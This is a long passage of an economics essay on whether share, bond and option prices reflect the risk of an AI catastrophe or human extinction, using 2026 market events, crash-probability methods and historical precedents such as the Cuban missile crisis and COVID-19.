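Without any chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times dividends. Extinction risk reduces the premium on AI shares because investors cannot benefit from insurance if they die. This effect would be hard to identify from share prices, because a slightly less likely singularity that everybody survives would produce similar ratios. A 0.8% chance of a singularity with no extinction risk gives ratios of 21.2 and 12.3, almost the same as a 1% chance with a one-in-five risk of extinction.

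The paper's simple formula gives much larger gaps than its table, with AI shares at about 76 times dividends and other shares at 13 when there is no extinction risk. The formula assumes that every later singularity would also multiply AI dividends by 3.2, which is impossible because their share of all dividends can't exceed 100%. A second singularity would raise that share from 32% to only 46%. The exact calculation allows for this, and working through the model's pricing equation one singularity at a time gives the table's 26.5.

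Chen wrote the paper's preface and most of an appendix, but AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude produced nearly everything else from his outline, including the proofs and code. He chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors himself. He says in the preface that Proposition 3, on why households might want to block AI development that benefits society overall, is wrong as written and holds only if there is no extinction risk. He blames his own instructions for the mistake, which the AI agents testing the paper failed to catch. The price-dividend ratios do not depend on that proposition.

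Such a premium could reflect expected dividend growth rather than fear. By the formula 1/(k − g), investors would also pay 26.5 times dividends for AI shares and 13.3 for others if they expected AI dividends to grow almost four percentage points faster each year. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but he concedes that part of the difference reflects higher earnings.

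If many investors were buying shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, those shares should cost more and earn less on average. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looks for such differences using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. It sorts the articles by type of risk and tests whether a share's sensitivity to each type helps explain its return. The results were consistent only for misinformation, not for the category that includes job losses and inequality. That category also covers AI's environmental damage, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. The data also end before investors' fears about AI and jobs lowered share prices in early 2026.

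Chen's mechanism differs from Caleb Maresca's in where frightened workers put their money. Maresca's workers can hold only safe assets, so their fear lowers bond yields. If workers can buy AI shares, the same fear raises share prices and may not change bond yields.

### The fall in software shares

In early 2026, investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released extensions for its Claude Cowork agent that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters fell nearly 18%, RELX 14% and LegalZoom 19.7% (Reuters, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026). An index of software companies fell 4% that day, erasing more than $285 billion in market value (*Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*).

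Investors cited the new tools as a reason, and shares in companies that sell competing services fell furthest, so the link to AI is well supported. It is less clear that investors had calculated the damage. "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later," a portfolio manager told Reuters. The selling then moved from one industry to the next. By 12 February, fears about companies that AI might hurt had contributed to a 1.6% fall in the S&P 500, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*.

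### The Citrini essay

Investors had therefore been selling these shares for almost three weeks when Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) appeared on Sunday 22 February. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028 and is, according to its preface, "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for tail risks. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI. The S&P 500 ends up 38% below its peak of October 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2%, as the theory predicts for a disaster that people survive.

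The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%. Many news reports blamed the essay, but Choe (2026) did not mention it in his Associated Press report on that day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. He pointed to President Trump's decision to raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%, and to continued selling of shares in companies that might lose out to AI.

Some of the largest falls had other explanations. IBM fell 13.2%, its largest daily drop since 2000, after Anthropic announced that Claude could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used on many IBM machines (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8%, which Choe linked to a tool that looks for weaknesses in software, introduced by Anthropic two days before the essay appeared.

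The evidence that the essay affected share prices is stronger for companies that had not just gained an AI competitor. American Express fell by 7.2% after "research flagging the risk of widespread AI-driven job losses", according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). In the essay, American Express suffers more than any other card company because its customers lose their jobs and AI agents avoid card fees. The delivery company DoorDash, which the essay presents as the clearest victim of AI shopping agents, fell by about 7% (Quartz's *Doomsday Substack post rattles markets*). Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the essay described.

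The timing within the day makes it less clear that the essay caused the selling. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, Sosnick (2026) noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly unchanged and briefly rose, although the essay had been public since Sunday. Traders may have taken a few hours to read its 7,000 words or to notice that others were selling.

In a more formal test, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares 31 companies over the three trading days around 24 February and finds the sharpest falls among suppliers of the older services that AI threatens most directly. That window includes the Monday of the essay, the COBOL announcement and the first market reaction to the new tariff, so the test can't settle what caused the falls. The paper describes its result as exploratory.

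Even if the essay caused the entire fall in the S&P 500, few investors can have believed it. The index stood at about 6,910 before that Monday. A 38% fall from the essay's imagined peak of around 8,000 would take it to about 4,960, which is 28% below 6,910. If investors assumed the index would otherwise stay at 6,910, a 1% fall means the risk-neutral probability of the scenario rose by about four percentage points. Investors' real estimate would have risen by less, because money is worth more in a depression.

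The essay reported almost no new facts. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) pointed out that technologists and economists had already been discussing these questions. In an efficient market, a story assembled from public information should not move prices. Either some investors had not thought the scenario through until they read the essay, or they sold because they expected others to. Citi's Heath Terry told Bloomberg that there weren't "a lot of strongly held convictions", so a doomsday story was enough to make some people sell.

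Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said the essay's "vibes-to-substance ratio" was undeniably high, but that the essay might still turn out to be right (PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*). The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

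The most defensible conclusion is that new products caused most of the fall in software shares, and that the essay probably helped spread the fear to card companies and delivery apps. This supports the view that traders can leave a well-known possibility out of prices until somebody describes how it would affect particular companies' revenue.

### How option prices reveal feared crashes

Option prices measure investors' fear of a crash more directly. Suppose a share index stands at 100. A put option that pays $1 for each point the index ends the month below 80 costs 30 cents, and a similar one with a threshold of 79 costs 27 cents. Buying the first and selling the second costs 3 cents. Together they pay $1 if the index ends at 79 or lower and nothing if it ends at 80 or higher. Ignoring a month's interest, the risk-neutral probability of a fall of about 20% or more is therefore 3%.

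The risk-neutral probability of a crash overstates the real one, because investors pay extra for money that arrives in a crash. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, correct for this by taking the viewpoint of an investor who has all her wealth in the S&P 500. They multiply the risk-neutral probability of each outcome by R^γ, where R is the value at the end of the month of each dollar invested in the index and γ measures the investor's risk aversion. This gives crashes less weight. They then rescale the results to add up to one. If γ is 2 and the index either falls by 25% or rises by 1%, a risk-neutral crash probability of 3% becomes a real one of about 1.7%.

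The correction matters most in frightening times, when uncorrected probabilities rise far too much, which Martin and Shi call the "crying wolf" problem. For a single company such as Nvidia, the method gives only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a crash, because how often the company's crashes coincide with those of the whole market can't be inferred from option prices. The lower limit successfully predicted how often shares fell by 10%, 20% or 30% over periods of one month to a year.

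Option prices are still consistent with a wide range of probabilities of a market fall, because traders quote them for only a limited number of thresholds. Zhuang (2026), in *The Physical Crash Frontier*, used weekly S&P 500 option prices from 2013 to 2023 to calculate the range for a 10% fall within about a month. The highest probability was typically two to three times the lowest.

The possibility of an enormous boom makes the range wider still. Investors would value a dollar very little after such a boom, so claims that pay out in one could have a tiny price even if its real probability were substantial. The more likely a boom is, the less probability is left for a crash. Zhuang shows that if γ is above 1 and nothing limits how far the index could rise, the same option prices are consistent with a crash probability close to zero. The paper avoids this by assuming a ceiling on the index,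 but that is harder to justify if investors take explosive growth from AI seriously.

### Options on AI shares in 2026

The data company OptionMetrics found that short-term protection against a crash in the ten largest S&P 500 companies became steadily more expensive from October 2025, while protection for the rest of the index did not. Those ten companies had produced most of the market's gains, and many are heavily involved in AI. This is only partial evidence of how worried investors were, and there appears to be no published estimate of the crash probability that option prices implied for AI shares in 2026.

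Schwab Network's *From Nvidia to the Nasdaq* (2026) reported rising demand for puts on whole indices a few days after the Citrini essay. Traders were calmer by August, when Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing* reported that options implied a 5.4% move in Nvidia's share price, up or down, on the day after its next results. The average over the previous twelve quarters had been 7.4%, and one options analyst saw "some complacency".

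Investors were worried again by the start of November, when technology shares were falling before the midterm elections. They were buying puts on AI shares and insurance against defaults by AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall* (2026) added that some were considering contracts tied to the price of computing capacity. These investors mainly feared that AI spending would not pay off, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI will become too powerful.

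Option prices do have some predictive value. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) tests whether options on individual American shares can identify which shares are about to crash. During the recent period dominated by AI and very large companies, its model rated a share that later crashed as riskier than one that didn't about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 71% in calm markets and 56% in turbulent ones.

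These probabilities, however, do not reflect the risk of extinction. A risk-neutral crash probability is the price of the pair of puts divided by the price of a bond that pays $1 on the same date, and a higher chance of extinction lowers both prices by the same proportion.

Put options would become more expensive only if investors expected share prices to collapse before an AI catastrophe, while they could still spend the payout. Few options last longer than about three years, so even that expectation would raise put prices only if investors thought the collapse was close.

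## How traders have treated rare disasters in the past

Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the closest evidence on how markets would treat its risk comes from earlier disasters and near-disasters. Investors seem to pay generously for protection against familiar kinds of crash, but they have often given little weight to an unfamiliar danger until it was happening.

### Disasters that investors know

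Shares have historically earned far more than short-term government debt, and ordinary economic ups and downs are much too mild to explain why. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) argues that investors demand the extra return because shares could collapse in a disaster. In the twentieth-century records of 35 countries, he counted 60 falls in output per person of 15% or more, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. A country therefore had about a 1.7% chance each year of entering such a disaster.

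Shares do badly in a disaster, when people most need money, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. If γ, which measures risk aversion, is 4 and consumption falls by half, an extra dollar becomes worth 16 times as much. In Barro's model, shares earn only 0.16 percentage points a year more than government bills if disasters never happen. With disasters as frequent and severe as in his data, the gap is 3.6 points, or 5.4 once he allows for company debt, which magnifies shareholders' losses. The actual gap in seven large rich economies was about 7 points.

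The size of the disasters matters more than their frequency. To explain the full 7 points, the yearly chance of a disaster would have to be 14% if disasters cut output by a quarter, but only 1% if they halved it.

Barro needs a γ of about 4, but Chow and colleagues' data on growth and interest rates suggested about 0.5. These figures conflict partly because the simple model uses γ to measure both how much people dislike risk and how strongly interest rates respond to growth. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, separate the two. They estimate risk aversion at about 3, but assume that an extra point of growth adds only 0.67 points to the interest rate. Investors could therefore fear disasters as much as Barro supposes without interest rates responding to growth as strongly as a γ of 4 would imply.

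Option prices provide more direct evidence. In *Tails, Fears and Risk Premia*, Bollerslev and Todorov (2011) used prices within each day to estimate how often sudden large moves should occur, then compared this with what investors paid for short-dated options that protect against them. They found that compensation for rare events made up a large part of the extra return on shares and varied greatly over time. However, the economist David Backus and two colleagues also studied option prices and concluded that Barro's estimates make extreme disasters too likely for the United States.

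Investors estimate much higher odds of a crash in surveys than history or option prices suggest. The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and professional investors since 1989. One question asks for the chance of a catastrophic crash, like those of October 1929 or October 1987, within the next six months. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) reports an average answer of 19.3%, while the historical frequency is between 1% and 1.7%. Milder versions of the question produced almost the same answers in a test on 500 people, so alarming wording does not seem to explain the high estimates.

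Emotion explains some of the exaggeration. *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) found that investors gave higher odds of a crash when there had recently been an earthquake, even though earthquakes have little to do with share prices. Investors' behavior matched these fears, since they put less money into mutual funds when their stated odds were higher.

Option traders were much calmer. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that option prices implied a 6.2% chance that shares of large companies would fall at least 15% within six months, after correcting for the extra value investors place on money in a crash. Such falls have happened about that often. Evidently, either people with exaggerated fears did not set option prices, or others traded against them.

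An options trader can compare the price of protection against a crash with a century of market crashes, and if the price is too high, someone can profit by selling at that price year after year. No such record exists for AI, so accurate prices for ordinary crashes give little reason to expect accurate prices for an AI catastrophe.

### Estimating huge disasters from small ones

Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, extended Pindyck and Wang's model of sudden capital losses to disasters much larger than any in their data. He first used their estimates and then a fatter tail, which makes large shocks more common relative to small ones.

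The fatter tail comes from a study by Robert Barro and Tao Jin of economic contractions of about 10% or more. Hanson combined it with Pindyck and Wang's estimate that 0.734 shocks of any size occur each year, most of them tiny. Together, these numbers imply a shock of at least 10% every two or three years. Barro and another co-author, José Ursúa, found contractions that large starting in only 3.8% of years. With that rate, the probability of losing at least a fraction L within T years becomes

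1 − exp[−0.038 × T × ((1 − L)/0.905)^6.27]

where 0.905 is the fraction that remains after the smallest contraction in Barro and Jin's sample. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Largest shock within 200 years | Pindyck and Wang's estimates | Fatter tail, as Hanson calculated it | Fatter tail, with the matching frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys at least 50% | 1.6 in 100,000 | 85% | 17% |
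| Destroys at least 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The correction lowers the estimated probability of huge disasters, which supports Hanson's conclusion that investors see little danger of one. But the estimates in the first column are too low to take literally. They come from a period without a catastrophic shock, and imply a 0.014% chance of losing 45% or more within two centuries. In Barro's data, output fell by at least that much in ten of 35 countries in a single century. All ten cases come from the Second World War, so they are closer to one disaster than to ten, and none was in the United States. Even so, an investor who knew this history would be unlikely to estimate the risk as that low.

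Hanson challenged anyone who disagreed with such low odds to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. One reader replied that traders pricing extreme risks assume they can exit their positions before disaster strikes. If so, prices reflect how much warning traders expect as well as how likely they think the disaster is. An AI catastrophe that traders expected to see coming would then have little effect on prices today, however likely they thought it was.

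### Risks that investors leave out

Some dangers have no effect on prices because investors don't consider them. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models investors who think only about the most likely outcomes. These investors want safe assets, so banks create securities that pay in full in every outcome the investors consider. The securities sell well because they seem as safe as government bonds. When bad news reminds investors of an outcome they had ignored, they all try to sell at once, and the price collapses even if that outcome is still unlikely.

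The model was inspired by the mortgage securities that rating agencies considered almost riskless before 2007. Yet in August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of risky mortgages in five scenarios for house prices. In the worst, which they called "meltdown" and gave a 5% probability, prices fell by 5% a year for three years and investors lost about 17% of the money lent. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) found that analysts generally understood what falling house prices would do to these mortgages but thought a large fall very unlikely.

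An outcome can be familiar to a bank's analysts and still have little influence on what the bank buys. This could be true of extinction from AI, since most bond traders have probably heard of it but may use models that leave it out.

### Why a neglected risk makes prices jump

Suppose a share is worth $100 in normal times and would be worth $40 after some disaster. Warning signs arrive one at a time, and each is twice as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each sign doubles the odds of disaster. The table compares a trader who starts with a probability of 1% and one who starts at zero. (It ignores interest and the extra value of money in a disaster.)

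| Warning signs so far | Probability for the trader who starts at 1% | What she would pay | What the trader who starts at zero would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | $99.40 | $100 |
| 1 | 2.0% | $98.81 | $100 |
| 2 | 3.9% | $97.67 | $100 |
| 3 | 7.5% | $95.51 | $100 |
| 4 | 13.9% | $91.65 | $100, then $91.65 once she accepts that the disaster is possible |

The second trader gives the disaster a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Her estimate can rise only after she adds the disaster to her list of possible outcomes. When she does, she takes all the evidence she had disregarded into account at once, and the price she is willing to pay drops by more than 8% in a day.

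The market price jumps only if many traders make this change together, for example after a shocking event or a widely read story. If they make it one by one over several years, the price drifts down much as it would if they had all been updating gradually. An observer of a slow decline therefore can't tell whether traders are weighing the evidence carefully or beginning to notice it one by one.

If bond traders who had ignored extinction all came to see a 10% chance of it within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would rise by up to 35 basis points. A one-day rise of that size would exceed the largest weekly rise between April 2025 and November 2026, so an event study would probably detect it. No such jump has occurred around AI releases, which suggests that no release has yet changed most traders' beliefs this much.

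Wars provide some evidence that surprise affects how share prices react. Brune, Hens and colleagues (2014) used news reports to estimate how likely international conflicts since the Second World War were to turn into wars. Share prices tended to fall as war became more likely and rise when it broke out, but they fell at the outbreak if the war came as a surprise. The falls before expected wars and at the start of unexpected ones fit the example above. The rise when an expected war begins is harder to explain, and Brune and colleagues rule out risk aversion and hopes of a quick end as explanations.

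### The first weeks of COVID-19

Investors seemed at first to ignore the danger of COVID-19. China confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus was spreading from person to person, and three days later it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. The S&P 500 still closed at a record high on 19 February. It fell 3.4% on 24 February, after an outbreak in northern Italy, and by 23 March it was 34% below its peak.

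The record high is weaker evidence than it seems that investors ignored the virus. If they had seen a 10% chance of a 34% fall, the virus should have lowered share prices by only about 3.4%, which good news could have hidden. Some prices did react early. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) found that shares in American companies with close trading links to China lagged behind others before the Italian outbreak. The ten-year Treasury yield also fell by nearly 0.4 percentage points between 17 January and 21 February. Traders seem to have treated the virus as a Chinese problem that would disrupt supplies and slow world growth.

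The price of insurance is better evidence that traders neglected the risk of a global pandemic. On the day of the record high, the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 options, was about 14, well below its long-run average. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman spent $27 million on insurance against corporate defaults and closed the position in March for $2.6 billion. Much of the relevant information had been public for weeks when he bought the insurance.

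This case supports the view that traders can overlook a danger they have read about, even when noticing it could make some of them very rich. But to profit, Ackman needed other investors to become frightened within weeks and his counterparties to survive and pay him. An AI catastrophe would meet these conditions only if it began with something like the Italian outbreak, a serious event that most people survived and that made the larger danger easy to imagine.

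### Risks people read about and risks they experience

Psychologists have found that people can overrate or underrate the same rare event, depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half had to discover them by pressing two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each press drew an outcome from that gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing.

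One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss to avoid the larger one, compared with only 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons.

Bad luck in sampling explains part of the difference. Students typically drew about 15 times in total, seven or eight times from each gamble. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven or eight draws is about 45%, so many students had no reason to fear the large loss. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which makes a rare event easy to forget.

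The same distinction may explain why investors overestimate the risk of some crashes and neglect the risk of others. Shiller's survey describes a crash and names two famous examples, and the investors who answer it overestimate the probability of a crash. Before 2007, most buyers of mortgage securities had never experienced a nationwide fall in house prices, and they underestimated the risk of one.

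Professional traders also make such errors, though less often than students do. List and Haigh (2005), in *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory Using Professional Traders*, tested students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that many people make inconsistently, giving a 1% chance of winning nothing far more weight than its size justifies.

Experience also affects how professionals invest real money. Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2016), in *Who Neglects Risk?*, studied managers of American mutual funds between 2003 and 2007. Inexperienced managers held about twice as much in securities backed by risky mortgages as experienced ones did. Inexperienced managers who had already suffered severe or recent losses behaved more like the experienced ones.

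People know about extinction only from descriptions, so the experiments suggest that those who read about it may give it too much weight. But a trader who relies on past data is more like the students who pressed buttons, and she may give extinction too little weight because her data will never include one. The experiments therefore don't show whether the market as a whole would overprice or underprice the risk, which depends on how much of the money belongs to people who have read the warnings and take them seriously.

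### How one disaster changes beliefs for good

Surviving a disaster can permanently change how likely people think disasters are. *The Tail That Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2020) models people who don't know how likely extreme events are and re-estimate the odds each year from all the data they have seen. The first extreme year changes their estimate a lot, while another ordinary year barely changes it because they have already seen many.

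Suppose a trader estimates the yearly chance of a disaster by dividing the number of disasters in her data by the number of years it covers. After 60 quiet years, her estimate is zero. A disaster the next year raises it to 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Another 30 quiet years lower it only to 1 in 91, or 1.1%, and it never returns to zero, because the disaster stays in the data. Kozlowski and colleagues use a smoother method that also raises the estimated odds of slightly larger and smaller disasters. They argue that this lasting change in beliefs helps explain why American output did not return to its earlier trend after the 2008 financial crisis.

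Traders who judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones will estimate it at zero, and each year without one will make them more confident in that estimate. If traders learn this way, the first serious AI accident could move prices more than years of warnings, and the effect could last much longer than the damage.

Historical data can never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that humanity has always survived, whatever the odds were. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from a long record of survival. Traders can learn about extinction only from theory, or from smaller events that they believe have similar causes.

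### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is probably the closest precedent for a market facing the possible end of civilisation. On the evening of 22 October, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street* (Finer, 2021) reports that American shares fell by 2.63% the day after the announcement. They had fallen further, by 6.95%, on 28 May that year for no clear reason.

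If a nuclear war would have cut share prices by three quarters, a 2.63% fall means that the risk-neutral probability of war rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Investors' real estimate would have risen by less, provided survivors could still collect and spend their money. But some of the danger may already have been in the price. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, note that newspapers had been reporting the arms build-up in Cuba and that share prices had been falling long before the speech. They do not consider the crisis a true black swan, because tension over Cuba had been growing since 1959.

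Finer finds that investors considered where the bombs would fall. He compared 601 companies by where they were headquartered, since military planners and the public expected the Soviet Union to aim at large cities. The day after the speech, shares in companies based in the ten largest metropolitan areas fell 0.73 percentage points more than those of similar companies elsewhere. Among the larger half of the companies, the difference was 0.99 points. Most of the gap closed as the crisis ended. The effect is small, but the comparison probably understates how much investors cared about location, because many companies also had factories and customers far from their headquarters.

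This is evidence against the historian Niall Ferguson's suggestion that investors could not grasp the scale of nuclear war or saw no point in acting on it. But the evidence concerns a war that most Americans thought the country could recover from, according to a 1963 survey, although most also put their own chance of surviving one at no better than even. Traders' purchases the day after the speech also suggest that they were preparing for shortages. Time (1962) reported that gold reached its highest price of the year in London and that speculators pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grain, copper, rubber and cotton.

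To judge whether shares fell far enough, Finer used opinion polls and the history of Cold War crises to estimate that a crisis of this kind had a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. If war halved survivors' consumption, the market's reaction fits this probability only if γ, which measures investors' aversion to risk, is 2.0. If war cut consumption by 90%, γ would have to be 1.4. Both values are far below the 3 or 4 that economists use when they explain ordinary share returns by the risk of disasters. Finer concludes that investors underreacted, disliked risk less than economists usually assume, or had beliefs that the polls did not capture.

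Treasury yields barely moved during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Bond traders may have ignored the danger, or, as Barro suggests, fears that the government would default after a nuclear war may have offset the usual demand for safe bonds. He adds that default would be especially likely if the war ended the world. Yields can therefore fail to reflect the threat of a catastrophe even when it is widely reported.

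Burdekin and Siklos question whether shorting shares could have paid off in a crisis that might have ended in near-total obliteration. They also note that the main share indices in France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their peaks around the start of the Second World War, when both countries were about to lose their independence. Finer has a similar doubt about options, because a nuclear war could have destroyed New York and Chicago, where the exchanges and many of the banks were, and left nobody to honour a winning option.

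If traders paid little for protection during the Cuban missile crisis, when many people expected to survive a nuclear war, the risk of human extinction from AI would probably affect share and option prices even less. The crisis differs from AI risk mainly in that it lasted about two weeks and followed years of public argument about nuclear weapons. An AI danger that grew over a decade would give traders more time to think, but they would not all have to consider it at the same moment.

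### Putting a price on an imagined disaster

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of the explosive. The insurers have no past cases to consult, but they can work out what they would owe because they know which buildings they cover.

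Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and another, trained in insurance, would independently estimate their probability and cost. The proposal is meant to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past experience. They say a scenario gets people to imagine an event they hadn't imagined before, and the trader who assigns a probability of zero never takes that step.

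Detailed stories could also make people too afraid, as descriptions of rare events tend to do in experiments. Carpenter and colleagues expect the separate estimates to guard against this, because an implausible story would receive a low probability even if it was vivid.

The method suits AI disasters that leave insurers, courts and customers in place, such as an attack on power grids or a biological weapon that kills thousands. Insurers have reason to estimate such losses carefully because they may have to pay for them. They would never have to pay a claim for human extinction, so they could leave that scenario out of their premiums without losing money.

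## What investors say and what they bet on

In September 2026, unusually public warnings gave investors reason to think about human extinction from AI. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of building a product that could kill everyone on earth. According to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe this could happen by the end of the decade. The same week, Evan Hubinger put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 10%. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, dismissed such figures as guesswork, including the estimate of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

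Axios asked investors and analysts about the dangers of AI. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" when asked whether investors cared, and the end of civilisation doesn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue, and that this kind of attention is what a company wants before it sells shares to the public. Dangerous AI may even increase sales, because if the models are powerful enough to threaten people, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, whatever the state of their budgets.

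Others saw a risk to their money, though not from extinction. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the broker Siebert, worries much more about an operational or security failure, like the flawed software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value a few years ago. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their shares.

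A journalist chose to call these few people, and none of them said that extinction was unlikely. Someone who privately put the chance of extinction at 10% could have given any of these answers. An investor can also act on a fear without naming it, for example by selling long-term assets and telling clients that the outlook is uncertain.

Prices may have moved a little. In *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026), the business commentator Scott Galloway called the reaction a "global panic" and linked to a news report that the warnings had pushed down Nasdaq futures, which are bets on the level of a technology-heavy share index. But the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown that month, and a slowdown would reduce profits even if AI endangered nobody.

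Joe Wiggins, who writes about investors' psychology, was struck by how calm people were about the risk from AI. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026), he imagines a new kind of nuclear power that provides cheap energy but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years. He thinks most people would refuse it. He thinks they are calm about AI because people judge a danger by the feelings it provokes, and AI provokes few. This may be why a written warning about AI has less effect than the written odds in the psychologists' experiments, where students who knew exactly what losing points would be like overreacted to a 10% chance of it.

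### Valuations and risk disclosures

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) spoofed the risk warnings that Anthropic's lawyers would have to write. In one, the company regrets its choice of words after suggesting that investors estimate its "terminal value", a standard term for profits in the distant future.

Anthropic warned investors about the risks of AI on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public. It wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company share this concern (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The risk section runs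 to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Nolan's account includes Amodei's personal estimate but no probability from the prospectus. This is normal, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and rarely say how likely each one is. Anthropic also described many of the dangers as business problems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage on models that improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down.

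Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic's public offering was the largest in history, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

The usual way of valuing such a company hides any allowance for the risk of extinction. Bankers forecast its revenue and multiply by a number taken from similar companies. A report on the IPO carried by Euronext gave a revenue forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so the first day's value was about nine times that. For comparison, it listed Palantir at 53 times its expected revenue for 2026, and SpaceX and Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Extinction would end all these companies, so if investors fear it, that fear has already lowered every multiple, and a banker who copies the multiples includes the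 discount without thinking about extinction.

Even a large discount for extinction risk would be hard to detect in the price. If investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion while seeing a 10% chance of extinction before it earned most of its profits, they would value it at about $1.94 trillion without that risk. If they saw a 25% chance, the top of Amodei's range, the value without the risk would be about $2.33 trillion. People disagreed by that much about the company's value for ordinary reasons. Before the IPO, bettors on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* saw an 18% chance of a value between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion and a 7% chance of one between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion.

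Analysts do put numbers on other risks. The data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus came out, and expected to revise the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once it knew who would control the company. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats AI safety as a matter of lawsuits, regulation, security costs, delayed products and lost trust. As SpaceX, which also develops AI, prepared for its IPO, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran worried most that it would overestimate the AI market and invest too much (Stocktwits' *Musk-Altman Rivalry Could Become A 'UFC Match' Funded By Shareholders*).

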